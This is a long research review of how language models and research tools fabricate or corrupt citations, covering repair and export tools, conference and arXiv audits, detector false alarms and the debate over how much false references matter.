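| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | not tested | 94.9% |

The single stage also made correct fields wrong more often. Of the 12,458 fields that GPT-5 and Claude had right in their drafts, 592 (4.8%) came out wrong. With two stages, the three models together made 0.8% of correct fields wrong. The rate fell from 4.3% to 1.0% for GPT-5 and from 5.3% to 0.4% for Claude.

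Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the two-stage version's better results to separating search from revision, since a model that only compares two entries has less to get wrong. But two other differences favoured that version. Its script used the link or DOI stored in the benchmark, while the single-stage model had to find one itself. The single-stage model also wrote every entry afresh, so some of the 4.8% is probably ordinary variation between two runs of the same model. The experiment shows what a model can do once someone has the right identifier, but not how much the separation itself contributes.

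Another worry is that clibib also supplied many of the benchmark's correct answers. Rao and Callison-Burch reply that the gains were larger in the three subjects where they had compared the answers with a second database, and smallest in materials science, where they had not. This is only partly reassuring, because the materials science drafts were already among the best, which left less to repair, and the second database contained only 22 of the 250 quantum computing papers.

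More than a fifth of the entries still had an error after the repair. One cause is missing records. In the single-stage test, clibib found nothing for 18.2% of lookups in AI, the highest rate of the four subjects. The repair also tends to leave replaced papers in place, and only two of the 14 became fully correct. This is partly because the model is instructed to keep its draft if the titles differ. In the cancer example, a correct record would have a different title from GPT-5's draft, so a model that follows the instructions would keep the wrong paper.

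A similar fix works for links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that 3% to 13% of the links from ten search-enabled systems were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. These links had probably never existed. When three models could call a link checker and correct themselves, the share of dead links fell below 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the checker but kept giving links that the checker had flagged. The checker doesn't test whether a working link opens the cited paper.

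### Leaving the model out of the copying

A model that has found the right record doesn't need to retype it. In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, Szeider (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on vague descriptions of 104 computer science papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". With web search alone, 28.2% of the entries were fully correct. When the model could search the DBLP bibliography but wrote the entries itself, 47.1% were fully correct, and over a third lacked details such as the DOI or page numbers. When the model only picked a record and a program saved that record directly to a file, 82.7% were fully correct.

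The model's own changes can be hard to spot. In the test with web search alone, it changed the author name Ma'mon Abu Hammad to "Manal Abu Hammad". Exporting entries directly from DBLP prevents such changes. The exported entries had no wrong fields in this test, partly because the correct answers also came from DBLP, so the result doesn't measure errors in DBLP itself.

Direct export didn't help the model pick the right paper. It chose the wrong one 15.7% of the time, about as often as when it typed the entries itself. Szeider attributes these errors to the vague descriptions and expects a model to do better if it could ask the user to choose between candidates.

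### Tools that cite only what they have retrieved

Some academic search tools apply the same idea to whole answers by letting the model cite only papers the tool has retrieved. One is OpenScholar, which researchers at the University of Washington and Ai2, a non-profit AI institute in Seattle, described in *Nature* in February 2026. It searches 45 million open-access papers, writes an answer that cites them, and then reviews and revises its draft. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) says the work led to the report-writing feature in Asta, the institute's research assistant.

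According to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), GPT-4o invented citations 78% to 90% of the time in the study, while OpenScholar's citation accuracy was similar to that of human experts. OpenScholar beat GPT-4o by only 6.1% on the correctness of its answers, so its advantage was mostly in its citations. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably narrow the gap. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'* (2026) uses "hallucination-free" in its subheading, which is a stronger claim than matching human experts, who also make citation errors.

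In Tay's test of Consensus and Undermind, the checker flagged seven of the 100 references as suspicious, but all seven were false alarms. The three worst cases from Undermind had no DOI, so the checker relied on their titles. Another reference was missing a word, with "Cite Unseen" given as "Unseen". The test found no fabrications in 100 references, but the true rate could still be up to about 3%. Tay also describes an older study by Aljamaan and colleagues (2024), which found essentially no fabricated references from two similar tools, Elicit and SciSpace.

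Tay warns that if a tool's catalogue includes a record of a fake paper, the tool can retrieve it and cite it with a valid tag. Tools also miss papers they can't access. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex found 42 of 102 known papers on the open web and 82 after a researcher logged in to a university library. The gap may be smaller in AI safety, where most papers are free to read.

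### Errors that remain when every source is real

Al Kalbani and colleagues also tested three tools without search. They gave each tool the same 102 papers, all of which mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern behind severe storms in western Europe, and asked for a supporting quotation and its page number from each paper. Codex gave 100 quotations, all word for word and with the right page number. Claude Code gave 101 accurate quotations, three with the wrong page number. Google's NotebookLM, which is built to answer only from uploaded documents, altered the wording in 7 of its 101 quotations and gave the right page number for only 42 of the other 94.

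The tools did worse at judging what the papers were about. A human review had found that 84 of the 102 mention the plume only in passing. Claude Code classed 40% of these as substantial discussions, NotebookLM 77% and Codex 79%. An author who trusted those labels could cite a paper as evidence on a subject it barely discusses.

The three tools then wrote reviews of the papers, and every article they cited was real. NotebookLM quoted directly only twice. One reference gave the wrong page, and the other credited a published paper with a sentence that appears only in a referee's comment on the manuscript. One review also repeated an error from several of the supplied papers, which describe the plume as a warm, moist layer. The 1968 paper that first described the plume has warm, dry air above a moist layer. A support check against one of the later papers would not have caught the error.

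## Nonexistent references in accepted conference papers

Published papers show which citation errors remain after revision and peer review. The best-known count comes from NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), a leading machine learning conference where researchers also present technical AI safety work. In January 2026, GPTZero announced that it had scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted for the 2025 meeting and found hundreds of hallucinated citations. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 of them.

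Reports differ on how many papers contained these references. GPTZero gives 51 in its text and 53 in the heading of its table. Goldman (2026) also gives 53 in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. The table has 100 entries under 51 distinct titles, so the published evidence supports 51. Either figure gives a rate of about 1.1%.

These are three of the entries:

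| Title in the reference | Authors in the reference | Venue or identifier | What GPTZero found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webvoyager: Building an end-to-end web agent with large multimodal models | John Doe and Jane Smith | arXiv:2401.00001 | A real title with false authors and another paper's number |
| Drivlme: A large-scale multi-agent driving benchmark | Firstname Lastname and Others | "URL or arXiv ID to be updated" | No match, but possibly a garbled reference to a real 2024 paper |
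| Deepfm: a factorization-machine based neural network for ctr prediction | Diederik P. Kingma and Jimmy Ba | ICLR 2015 | One real paper's title with another's authors, year and venue |

The number 2401.00001 is the first in arXiv's sequence for January 2024, so the link was certain to open a real page. Anyone who read the first two entries should have questioned them. The third is harder to spot because Kingma and Ba are famous for a paper at that conference in that year.

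GPTZero's report also advertises a detector that the company sells. A month earlier, the company had published 50 hallucinated citations from papers under review for ICLR 2026 (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Three to five reviewers had missed each one. Goldman reports that ICLR then hired GPTZero to check future submissions. GPTZero says that a person checked every flagged NeurIPS reference, but that person was a GPTZero employee.

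An independent check supports GPTZero's list. Stringhini and Blackburn (2026), in *Is This the Real Life?*, ran their own free tool, Hallucinator, on 50 of the papers. It flagged 71 of GPTZero's 100 references, and the two researchers confirmed them by hand. It did not flag the other 29 because corrected versions of the papers had already fixed 26 and the tool misread the titles of three. It also found 36 hallucinated references that GPTZero had not listed, bringing the total to 136 faulty references out of about 2,650, or roughly 5%.

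Of Hallucinator's 172 flags, 65 were false alarms. It had misread the PDF in 32 cases, and in 10 the cited work was missing from its sources. The other 23 involved author lists. Some of these flags were for reports on GPT-4 and DeepSeek's models, which papers had cited under the company's name. Safety researchers cite many company reports like these, so they should expect similar false alarms.

### Safety papers on GPTZero's list

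None of the 51 titles mentions jailbreaks. Two mention alignment, but one is about learning user preferences for recommendations and the other about matching slices of tissue. A reasonable rule is to count a paper as safety research if its title names an attack on an AI system, harmful output from a language model, or an explanation of how a model works. Four papers qualify, and they account for seven of the 100 references:

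| Paper | Subject | References listed |
|---|---|---|
| *MIP against Agent* | Malicious images that hijack computer-using agents | 1 |
| *Redefining Experts* | Interpretable methods for reducing toxic output | 2 |
| *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* | Efficient explanations of model predictions | 2 |
| *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* | The algorithms that trained models carry out | 2 |

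A broader definition that also includes papers on memorised training data, privacy, uncertainty and misleading correlations gives eight papers and 25 references, 13 of them from a single paper on uncertainty. Neither count gives an error rate for safety research, because GPTZero did not report how many of the 4,841 papers were on these subjects.

Both references in the paper on linear transformers misuse the names of well-known interpretability researchers. One credits Chris Olah, Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda and others with an article, "Transformer circuits", in the journal *Distill*. Most of the names match a real paper, but the title, publisher and year do not. The other credits "Nanda, N." with a 2023 work on "induction heads in GPT-2" that GPTZero could not find. A reviewer who knows the field would recognise the names and the subject, and might well not check further.

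### Fabricated or corrupted

GPTZero's definition of a hallucinated citation includes references to real papers with added or missing authors, paraphrased titles, or first names guessed from initials. It excludes spelling mistakes, dead links and other errors that a person could plausibly have made. The 100 entries therefore include both fabricated citations and corrupted citations of real papers.

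Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted them by kind, giving each reference a main fault and a second one:

| Ansari's category | Meaning | Main fault | Second fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | Nothing matches a real work | 66 | 1 |
| Partial attribute corruption | Real and false details mixed | 27 | 3 |
| Identifier hijacking | A working identifier for a different paper | 4 | 29 |
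| Placeholder hallucination | Unfilled text such as "Firstname Lastname" | 2 | 4 |
| Semantic hallucination | A plausible title for a work that doesn't exist | 1 | 63 |

About two-thirds of the references on the list are fabricated and about a quarter are corrupted. A third have a mismatched identifier as their main or second fault. According to GPTZero's notes, about a dozen of the 100 have the title of a real paper, so a check that looks only for the title would miss some of the corrupted ones.

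Ansari's main conclusion is that every reference combined several faults, and that this explains why reviewers missed them. But the method required a second fault for each reference, so finding one in 100% of them is weak evidence. Almost any invented reference will also have the most common second fault, a plausible title. Ansari coded the 100 references alone, with no second person to test the categories, and put two references in different main categories even though they had the same faults: no matching title or author, and an arXiv number for a different paper.

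One of those two also shows that judging a reference can depend on knowing what the authors meant to cite. *AutoSciDACT*, a paper on automated discovery, credited "Mineclip" to Mehdi Azabou and others. Ansari classed the reference as a total fabrication. The paper's authors then told GPTZero that something had gone wrong when they generated the reference, and that they had meant "Mine your own view", a 2021 paper whose first author is Azabou. A reader had almost no way to work that out.

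Ansari also suggests that a model learned one false reference from contaminated training data, because an earlier preprint contained the same one. The preprint and the NeurIPS paper are both called *NFL-BA* and apply near-field light bundle adjustment to the same mapping problem. The preprint is probably an earlier version of the paper, in which case the authors may have carried the reference over.

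### RefChecker and the one-in-twenty figure

*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026), a later study, reports a much higher rate. It scanned accepted papers from NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML and USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference. In 2025, roughly one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two likely hallucinated references. Some papers had five or more, and the scan also flagged references in award-winning papers.

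The study counts a reference only if the work does not exist or its author list is substantially wrong. It does not count wrong years or venues, citations of preprints that have since appeared in journals, or minor variations in names. The definition therefore covers fabricated citations and the worst of the corrupted ones.

The scan used RefChecker, a free program. As Russinovich explains in *RefChecker*, its documentation, the version from May 2026 works in three stages:

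1. The program looks up each reference in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Crossref, DBLP and the ACL Anthology, a catalogue of language-processing papers. It flags a reference if none of them has the work, if a DOI, arXiv number or link is broken or leads elsewhere, or if fewer than 60% of the cited authors match. The author test applies only to references with at least three authors.
2. A language model searches the web for a page devoted to the flagged work. A mention in another paper's reference list is not enough, since a fabricated reference can appear there too.
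3. If the model finds a likely source, the program compares its title, authors and year with the reference. If they still disagree, the error stands.

A reference to the MMLU paper with four of its seven authors right would score 57% and go on to the second stage. With five right, it would score 71% and pass the author test despite two false names.

Without the strict definition, ordinary errors would dominate the results. The documentation includes a sample report on the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The report lists 55 errors, including a cited author's name written as "Minh-Thang Luong" instead of "Thang Luong".

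Authors can also run the program on their own work. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), a study of whether Claude Opus 5 accepts false claims, reports that such a check produced 19 warnings for 26 references. All of them came from harmless differences between preprints and published versions or between forms of a venue's name. The paper also notes that the check does not show that every source supports the claims near it.

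One conference-sized scan with RefChecker cost about $0.04 per paper. At that price, checking all 21,575 papers submitted to the NeurIPS 2025 main track would cost about $860.

### Why the two rates differ

GPTZero's 1.1% is the share of papers with at least one flagged reference, whereas the one-in-twenty figure counts only papers with at least two. In GPTZero's table, only 29 papers have two or more, or 0.6% of those scanned. At that threshold, the one-in-twenty rate is about eight times GPTZero's.

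Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counted. GPTZero said it had found hundreds of cases but published only 100, all confirmed by hand, and it tried to leave out human mistakes. Russinovich and colleagues counted any reference that broke their rule, whatever the cause. They report increases after ChatGPT's release at several of the conferences, which implies that some references in earlier papers also broke the rule.

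False alarms may also account for some of the difference. More than a third of Hallucinator's flags were false, although RefChecker's web search should resolve many such cases. GPTZero's count is best treated as a minimum, and the one-in-twenty figure as a program's estimate.

Even a low rate of bad references can affect many papers. In the RefChecker study the *reference-level rate*, the share of all references that are faulty, was usually below 1%. Suppose it is 0.5% and each paper has 50 references, close to the average of 53 in the papers that Stringhini and Blackburn checked. If the faults are independent, the share of papers with at least one is

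$$1 - 0.995^{50} \approx 0.22$$

and the share with at least two is

$$1 - 0.995^{50} - 50 \times 0.005 \times 0.995^{49} \approx 0.026$$

In practice, faulty references cluster, since an author who lets a model write one reference may let it write several. The same 0.5% rate means an average of one faulty reference for every four papers. If they always came in groups of five, only 5% of papers would have any, but all of those would have more than one. Clustering lowers the share of papers with at least one faulty reference and can raise the share with at least two. The one-in-twenty figure would fit a faulty-reference rate of 0.5% with clustering or about 0.7% without it.

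The references on GPTZero's list are strongly clustered. The 100 references appear in 51 of 4,841 papers, and four of those papers contain 28 of the references. If the references had been distributed at random, they would have appeared in about 99 papers.

### Six years of published papers

Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025. The earlier papers provide a baseline from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A program flagged 2,530 references for which it found no closely matching title, and sixteen people then spent about a month checking these by hand. They found that 1,301 were real papers and 490 were other sources, such as websites and code repositories. The remaining 739 were invalid. Nobody could trace 603 of them, and the other 136 had serious errors in their details. At least one invalid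 reference appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07%.

| Year | Papers with at least one invalid reference |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.85% |
| 2021 | 0.76% |
| 2022 | 0.96% |
| 2023 | 0.88% |
| 2024 | 0.98% |
| 2025 | 1.61% |

The 2025 rate is 81% above the average for the previous five years. But the rate before ChatGPT was already more than half the 2025 rate, so an untraceable published reference does not by itself prove that a model invented it. For instance, a 2022 USENIX Security paper cites a conference paper that does not appear in that conference's complete proceedings. Xu and colleagues suggest that AI agents able to write whole sections caused the rise in 2025, though they acknowledge that their data cannot establish the cause.

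Some citation errors come from the records that authors copy. Sixteen papers cited AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust, under the same wrong title. Xu and colleagues traced the error to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts papers and their reviews. Anyone who exported the entry from there would have reproduced the error, even without using a language model.

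The increase occurred only at AI conferences, where the number of papers with invalid references rose from 108 in 2024 to 225 in 2025. At the four security conferences, the number fell from 12 to 10. At USENIX Security, the audit found only 12 invalid references in all six years, in 0.57% of papers. This is hard to reconcile with the RefChecker result for the same conference, where about 5% of the 2025 papers had at least two.

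One possible reason for the gap is that Xu and colleagues again checked only titles. If this explains most of the gap, most of RefChecker's flags at USENIX Security are references to real papers with badly wrong author lists. Xu and colleagues' program may also have missed fabricated references because it accepted titles found through an ordinary web search, which could turn up a fabricated title in the paper that cited it. They found no invalid references in a sample of 400 that the program had accepted, but a sample of that size cannot rule out a miss rate of 0.75%, about twenty times the rate of invalid references they found. RefChecker's false alarms could also account for part of the gap.

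Audits of other conferences also found that the problem is recent. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe examined all papers from three major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, including workshop papers. Nearly 300 contained hallucinated citations, and most of those papers were from 2025. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) identified 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026. Most of the references that had looked suspicious were real works cited with ordinary errors.

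### Why reviewers miss them

Xu and colleagues also surveyed 94 researchers, 30 of whom answered questions about reviewing. Of these, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 said they had never suspected a fake one in a submission. With so few reviewers, the true shares could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower. The researchers also volunteered through social media or in reply to emails, so people who care about citations may have been more likely to respond.

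Lack of time makes it hard for reviewers to check references. A reviewer with five papers of 50 references each would need more than four hours to look them all up at a minute apiece, in addition to the time spent evaluating the papers. In 2025, NeurIPS told reviewers to flag hallucinations, but its main track also received 21,575 submissions, up from 12,343 in 2023.

A fake reference can also be hard to spot for the researcher named as its author. Stringhini and Blackburn report that, while screening submissions to ICWSM, a conference on social media research, they found an invented paper attributed to another of the conference's chairs. Its title closely resembled that of a paper the chair had written, and the chair had to check their own publication record to confirm that the invented paper was not theirs.

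Of those surveyed, 91.5% said that authors bear the main responsibility for catching these errors. Among the 75 who used AI tools for research, 86.7% said they always verified references that came from AI, but 17.3% said they had cited papers suggested by AI without reading them. The same person can do both, since confirming that a paper exists doesn't require reading it. In the full sample, 41.5% copied BibTeX entries without checking them.

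Xu and colleagues interpret this as a gap between what researchers claim and what they do. It may equally show that people distrust chatbots but trust Google Scholar, whose "cite" button was the most common source of references. Either way, an author who checks only the references known to come from AI will miss any that a model added or changed while formatting the list.

Readers who notice a suspicious reference may not report it. In the same survey, 44.4% chose to check such a reference privately or ignore it. About 70% strongly supported automatic checks at submission.

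### How much one false reference matters

The NeurIPS board responded to GPTZero's list by saying that more work was needed to establish what the findings meant. According to Goldman, it said that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, the papers' content was "not necessarily invalidated". The board gave the example of authors who describe a real work to a model and ask it for a BibTeX entry. Rao and Callison-Burch's tests showed that this is a realistic way to get a wrong entry. But according to Shmatko and colleagues, the conference's own policy treats hallucinated citations as grounds for rejecting a paper or revoking its acceptance.

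Some entries on the list look like minor errors in citing a real work. A reference to *MuSR*, a reasoning test, has the right title but leaves out two authors, adds one who wasn't involved and names the wrong conference. A reader could still find the paper in seconds. Ansari disputes the argument that such errors are harmless, because citations also provide evidence and give credit. Only the point about credit clearly applies to the *MuSR* reference.

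The strongest criticism of the board concerns references that readers cannot trace. *Machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica Hullman's 2026 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, compares them to invented experimental results. Authors cite earlier work to support their claims, so she thinks a conference that tolerates made-up references, whatever their cause, is tolerating made-up evidence. She cares less about whether NeurIPS makes authors correct or retract the 2025 papers than about the signal it sends to future authors.

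In a comment under the post, a commenter who is apparently Gelman asks why authors include references at all if errors in them do not matter. The commenter compares the board's response to that of researchers who find a major error in their data analysis and always say that it does not change their conclusions.

These arguments hold even if the authors were honest. Hullman describes a friend who gave a model a complete and correct reference list and asked it only to fix the formatting. The model added a nonexistent paper and listed the friend among its authors. In another comment, Gelman recalls that a copy editor once introduced a major error into the second sentence of one of his papers. He recommends having software list its suggested changes for the author to accept one at a time, instead of letting it return a new version.

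Another commenter argues that many citations are a formality, such as those for the statement that a disease is harmful, and that the seriousness of a false citation should depend on the sentence it supports. This distinction is useful for judging the board's argument, which holds for a safety paper that demonstrates a new attack, since the attack works whether or not a reference in the introduction exists. But the argument doesn't cover a paper that relies on nonexistent work to claim that a defence stops such attacks, because that claim has lost its support.

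Stringhini and Blackburn point out that when a model writes a claim and then invents a source for it, replacing the source leaves the model's claim in the paper. They regard hallucinated references as misconduct and favour desk rejection, or rejection without a full review. As conference chairs, they used Hallucinator to find such references, checked each flag by hand, and rejected 8 of 408 submissions to ACSAC 2025, a security conference. USENIX Security rejected 21 of 1,181 in its first round for 2026.

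## The count across arXiv and arXiv's one-year ban

Accepted conference papers are a small share of what researchers read and cite. Zhao and colleagues looked beyond them, auditing 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 to August 2025. They estimate that by the end of that period, about one in 250 references in new arXiv papers named a work that doesn't exist.

### Searching for each title

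The audit set aside the 18.2% of references that gave no title. The rest went through three stages:

1. A program searched for each title in a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and compared it with the 20 most similar records. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, removed references to anything other than scholarly work, such as news stories, theses, blog posts and company reports. If the software had misread a title, the model extracted it again and the program repeated the search. That left 1.54% of the references unmatched.
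3. The program searched Google Scholar for the remainder. It accepted a reference if it found the paper itself, or if at least three other records cited or mentioned the title.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues set out lenient rules for matching titles in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*. Two titles match if three or fewer edits turn one into the other, or if the characters inserted and deleted total at most 10% of their combined length. For two 60-character titles, the second rule allows six changed letters. Titles also match if the longer one begins or ends with the shorter. A made-up paper called "Concrete problems in AI safety for household robots" would therefore count as real, because "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is a real paper from 2016. Zhao and colleagues chose these rules so that matching errors would tend to lower the count.

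The second stage matters for AI safety, where authors often cite blog posts and company reports. The audit covers only their references to papers and scholarly books.

### Subtracting the errors that were already there

Some real works fail all three stages, because no catalogue lists them or because the software garbled the reference. For example, the first version of the preprint *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (2026) reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced to any work. A later version withdrew the finding because the program had read references from PDFs, where a lost space can make a real identifier look invented and a fragment of a table can look like an untraceable reference.

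Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by using the overall rate of unmatched references instead of judging each reference. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, that rate was fairly steady, and chatbots could not have caused it. The researchers treat this earlier rate as the program's ordinary error and count only the excess above it.

Suppose the program fails to find 3 references in every 1,000 in late 2022, and 7 in every 1,000 in August 2025. The excess is 4 in 1,000, or 0.4%. Nobody can tell from this which four of the seven are false, but the chance that any one of them is false is

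$$p = \frac{\text{excess}}{\text{excess} + \text{baseline}} = \frac{4}{4 + 3} \approx 0.57$$

The actual calculation also compares references to the same journal or conference over time. Otherwise, a shift towards citing obscure journals could look like a rise in hallucination.

The subtraction works only if ordinary errors stay constant. They might not, partly because catalogues have had years to index the works cited in 2022 but only months to index the newest works cited in 2025. The Google Scholar search should find most of those newest works. Eight students also tested the method by searching the web, without language models, for 100 unmatched references from each of the four collections. In every collection, the share they judged nonexistent agreed with the calculated *p* within the margin of error, about ten percentage points either way. The check therefore rules out a large bias but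 not a small one.

### Rates in August 2025

| Collection | Papers audited | Nonexistent references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (mainly social science and law preprints) | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles) | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The PubMed Central papers were a random tenth of that archive's recent articles, and the monthly number appears to be scaled up to the whole archive. The estimate of 146,932 for 2025 is the total for all four collections. Because the data ended in August, Zhao and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the earlier months and used it to project the rest of the year.

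The arXiv papers averaged about 30 references, so a rate of 0.39% means roughly one nonexistent reference for every nine papers. The rate for AI safety is probably higher than for arXiv as a whole, because much technical safety work appears in computer science, which had markedly higher rates than most fields.

### A few false references in many papers

The audit suggests that most of these references are spread across many papers, rather than concentrated in a few that a chatbot wrote almost entirely. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of arXiv papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Papers with at least half their references unmatched were a larger part of the problem on SSRN, where the two shares rose by 7.4 and 2.0 points.

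This is consistent with the clustering in the NeurIPS papers. A paper with three invented references out of 30 falls in the lightly affected group, yet it has far more than its share of invented references. The thin spread is worse for readers, because a reference list that is 95% correct gives them little reason to suspect the rest.

Zhao and colleagues also ran Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, on a tenth of arXiv abstracts. Subfields with more AI-written text had more nonexistent references, with a correlation of 0.44. A second detection method gave 0.36, and the pattern also held between individual papers. The first correlation accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields, and a chatbot's use in polishing an abstract is not direct evidence that it compiled the bibliography. Still, the correlation and the timing together make language models the most likely main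 cause of the false references.

The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, even though many researchers were already using chatbots to write by early 2023. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise followed the arrival of AI search and research assistants that supply citations automatically. If so, these tools, which people trust because they search, may have done more damage than plain chatbots.

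### What a title search misses

Like the tests by Xu and colleagues, the audit searched only for titles, so it misses most corrupted citations. Even the reference Tramèr found on his profile would pass. A title search also shows improvement when models write real titles but still invent the co-authors.

The audit can't detect unsupported citations, which Zhao and colleagues describe as more common and harder to detect than invented titles. The 0.39% is therefore a cautious estimate of one kind of error, and it doesn't mean that the other 99.61% of references are sound.

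### What moderators and journals let through

arXiv does not referee papers, but its moderators reject some submissions. One of Zhao's co-authors is Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, and the group was able to examine 30,981 rejected submissions. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected submissions were nonexistent, several times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators were thus turning away a disproportionate share of the false references, but an estimated 78.8% still reached the site.

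arXiv's moderators weren't systematically checking references, so that figure doesn't measure how often such checks fail. They usually look at the title and abstract, and at the paper itself if something seems wrong or a screening program flags it. Papers with invented references tend to have other faults, and moderators caught some of these papers because of those other faults.

To see what journals catch, Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and checked their published versions in PubMed Central. An estimated 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained after refereeing, revision and copy-editing.

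The sample includes only preprints that a journal accepted, so it leaves out any that editors rejected because of their references. Such rejections may be common. Naddaf and Quill report that Grounded AI, which sells a reference checker to publishers, finds about ten times as many problem citations in submitted manuscripts as in published papers. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told them that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 over fake references. The two results are consistent if editors who check for false references reject the papers that contain them, while editors who don't check publish those papers with nearly all the false references intact.

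A journal's standing offers little protection against fabricated citations. The most influential tenth of biomedical journals had clearly lower rates and the least influential tenth had clearly higher ones, but among the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend.

### How a search comes to confirm a false reference

Google Scholar lists works found only in other papers' reference lists and marks them "[citation]". A reference to a nonexistent paper in an online article can therefore get its own entry, with a title, authors and a count of citing papers. Another author who searches for the title will find the entry and may take it as confirmation that the paper exists. If that author cites it too, the count rises and the entry looks more convincing to the next person who searches.

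Zhao and colleagues found that entries of this kind, which have no traceable publication, had increased steeply since 2024 in all four collections. Their program therefore required three mentions before it accepted a title on this evidence. The threshold is a compromise, since a false reference copied by three papers would pass as real.

False works can also have pages and DOIs. Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, describes a study by researchers at Samsung and the University of Warsaw of names that language models often give to invented experts, such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. The researchers found 1,655 records under such names on Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. The records list journals that don't exist and false publication dates. But anyone with a free account can upload to Zenodo and receive a genuine DOI, and Google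 Scholar and Semantic Scholar index these authors without checking them.

A check that a DOI works would accept all of these records, and a title search in Semantic Scholar could accept many. Zhao and colleagues used Semantic Scholar as one of their two main catalogues, so they may have missed references to such works.

A safer way to check that a cited work exists is to look for it in the publication where it supposedly appeared. When *Nature*'s journalists checked references by hand, they followed the link, searched the web, and then looked in the cited journal's archives. The last step exposes both kinds of false record, because an entry copied from someone's bibliography will be missing from the journal's contents, and an invented journal has no archive.

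### One biomedical paper in 277

In May 2026 *The Lancet* published an audit of almost 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. It was by Topaz and colleagues, who later tested 26 models on biomedical references. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a program looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record it found with the details in the paper. If they didn't match, the program searched for the work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It counted the reference as fabricated if the work was in none of them, and as an ordinary error if the work existed under a different identifier.

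The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the rate was one in 458, and between New Year and mid-February 2026 it reached one in 277. Most of the affected papers had only one or two, but a paper on urinary surgery had 18 among the 30 references checked. By February 2026, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

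Topaz and colleagues estimate that 91% of the references the program flagged as fabricated really were. At that precision, about 3,680 of the flagged references are fabricated and 360 are false alarms. If the false alarms are spread evenly across papers, the rate falls from one in 277 to about one in 300.

Correcting for false alarms also changes the trend. The audit found four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 51.3 at the end of 2025, a more than 12-fold rise. The 360 false alarms average about 1.5 per 10,000 papers. If that rate was constant, false alarms would account for over a third of the 2023 figure and very little of the later one. Subtracting them, as Zhao and colleagues do with their baseline, would make the rise closer to 20-fold.

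Precision does not measure how many fabricated references the program missed, and Practical Neurology notes that the validation did not estimate this number. The program probably missed a great many, because the audit only checked references that had a PubMed identifier. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that this excluded 23% of references. A reference to a nonexistent paper is especially likely to lack an identifier.

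Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 nonexistent references in August 2025 alone, twice what the *Lancet* audit by Topaz and colleagues found there in more than three years. As a share of references, Zhao's rate is about 20 times the *Lancet* rate for late 2025. Some of the difference may arise because Zhao's figure is a statistical estimate, while the *Lancet* audit counted individual cases. But the most obvious cause is that the *Lancet* audit checked only references with identifiers, so its figure of one in 277 is best read as a minimum. It also leaves out other kinds of error. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that the audit represents "low-hanging fruit" and that AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete are the bigger problem.

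It is also unclear whether language models or publishing software attached the wrong identifiers. Topaz and colleagues describe fabricated references with identifiers that belong to unrelated papers, which look model-generated. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article argues that few journals ask authors for PubMed identifiers, and that software run by publishers or PubMed Central probably added many of them by matching each reference to the nearest real paper. If so, a publisher's software can make a false reference look more genuine than it did in the author's manuscript.

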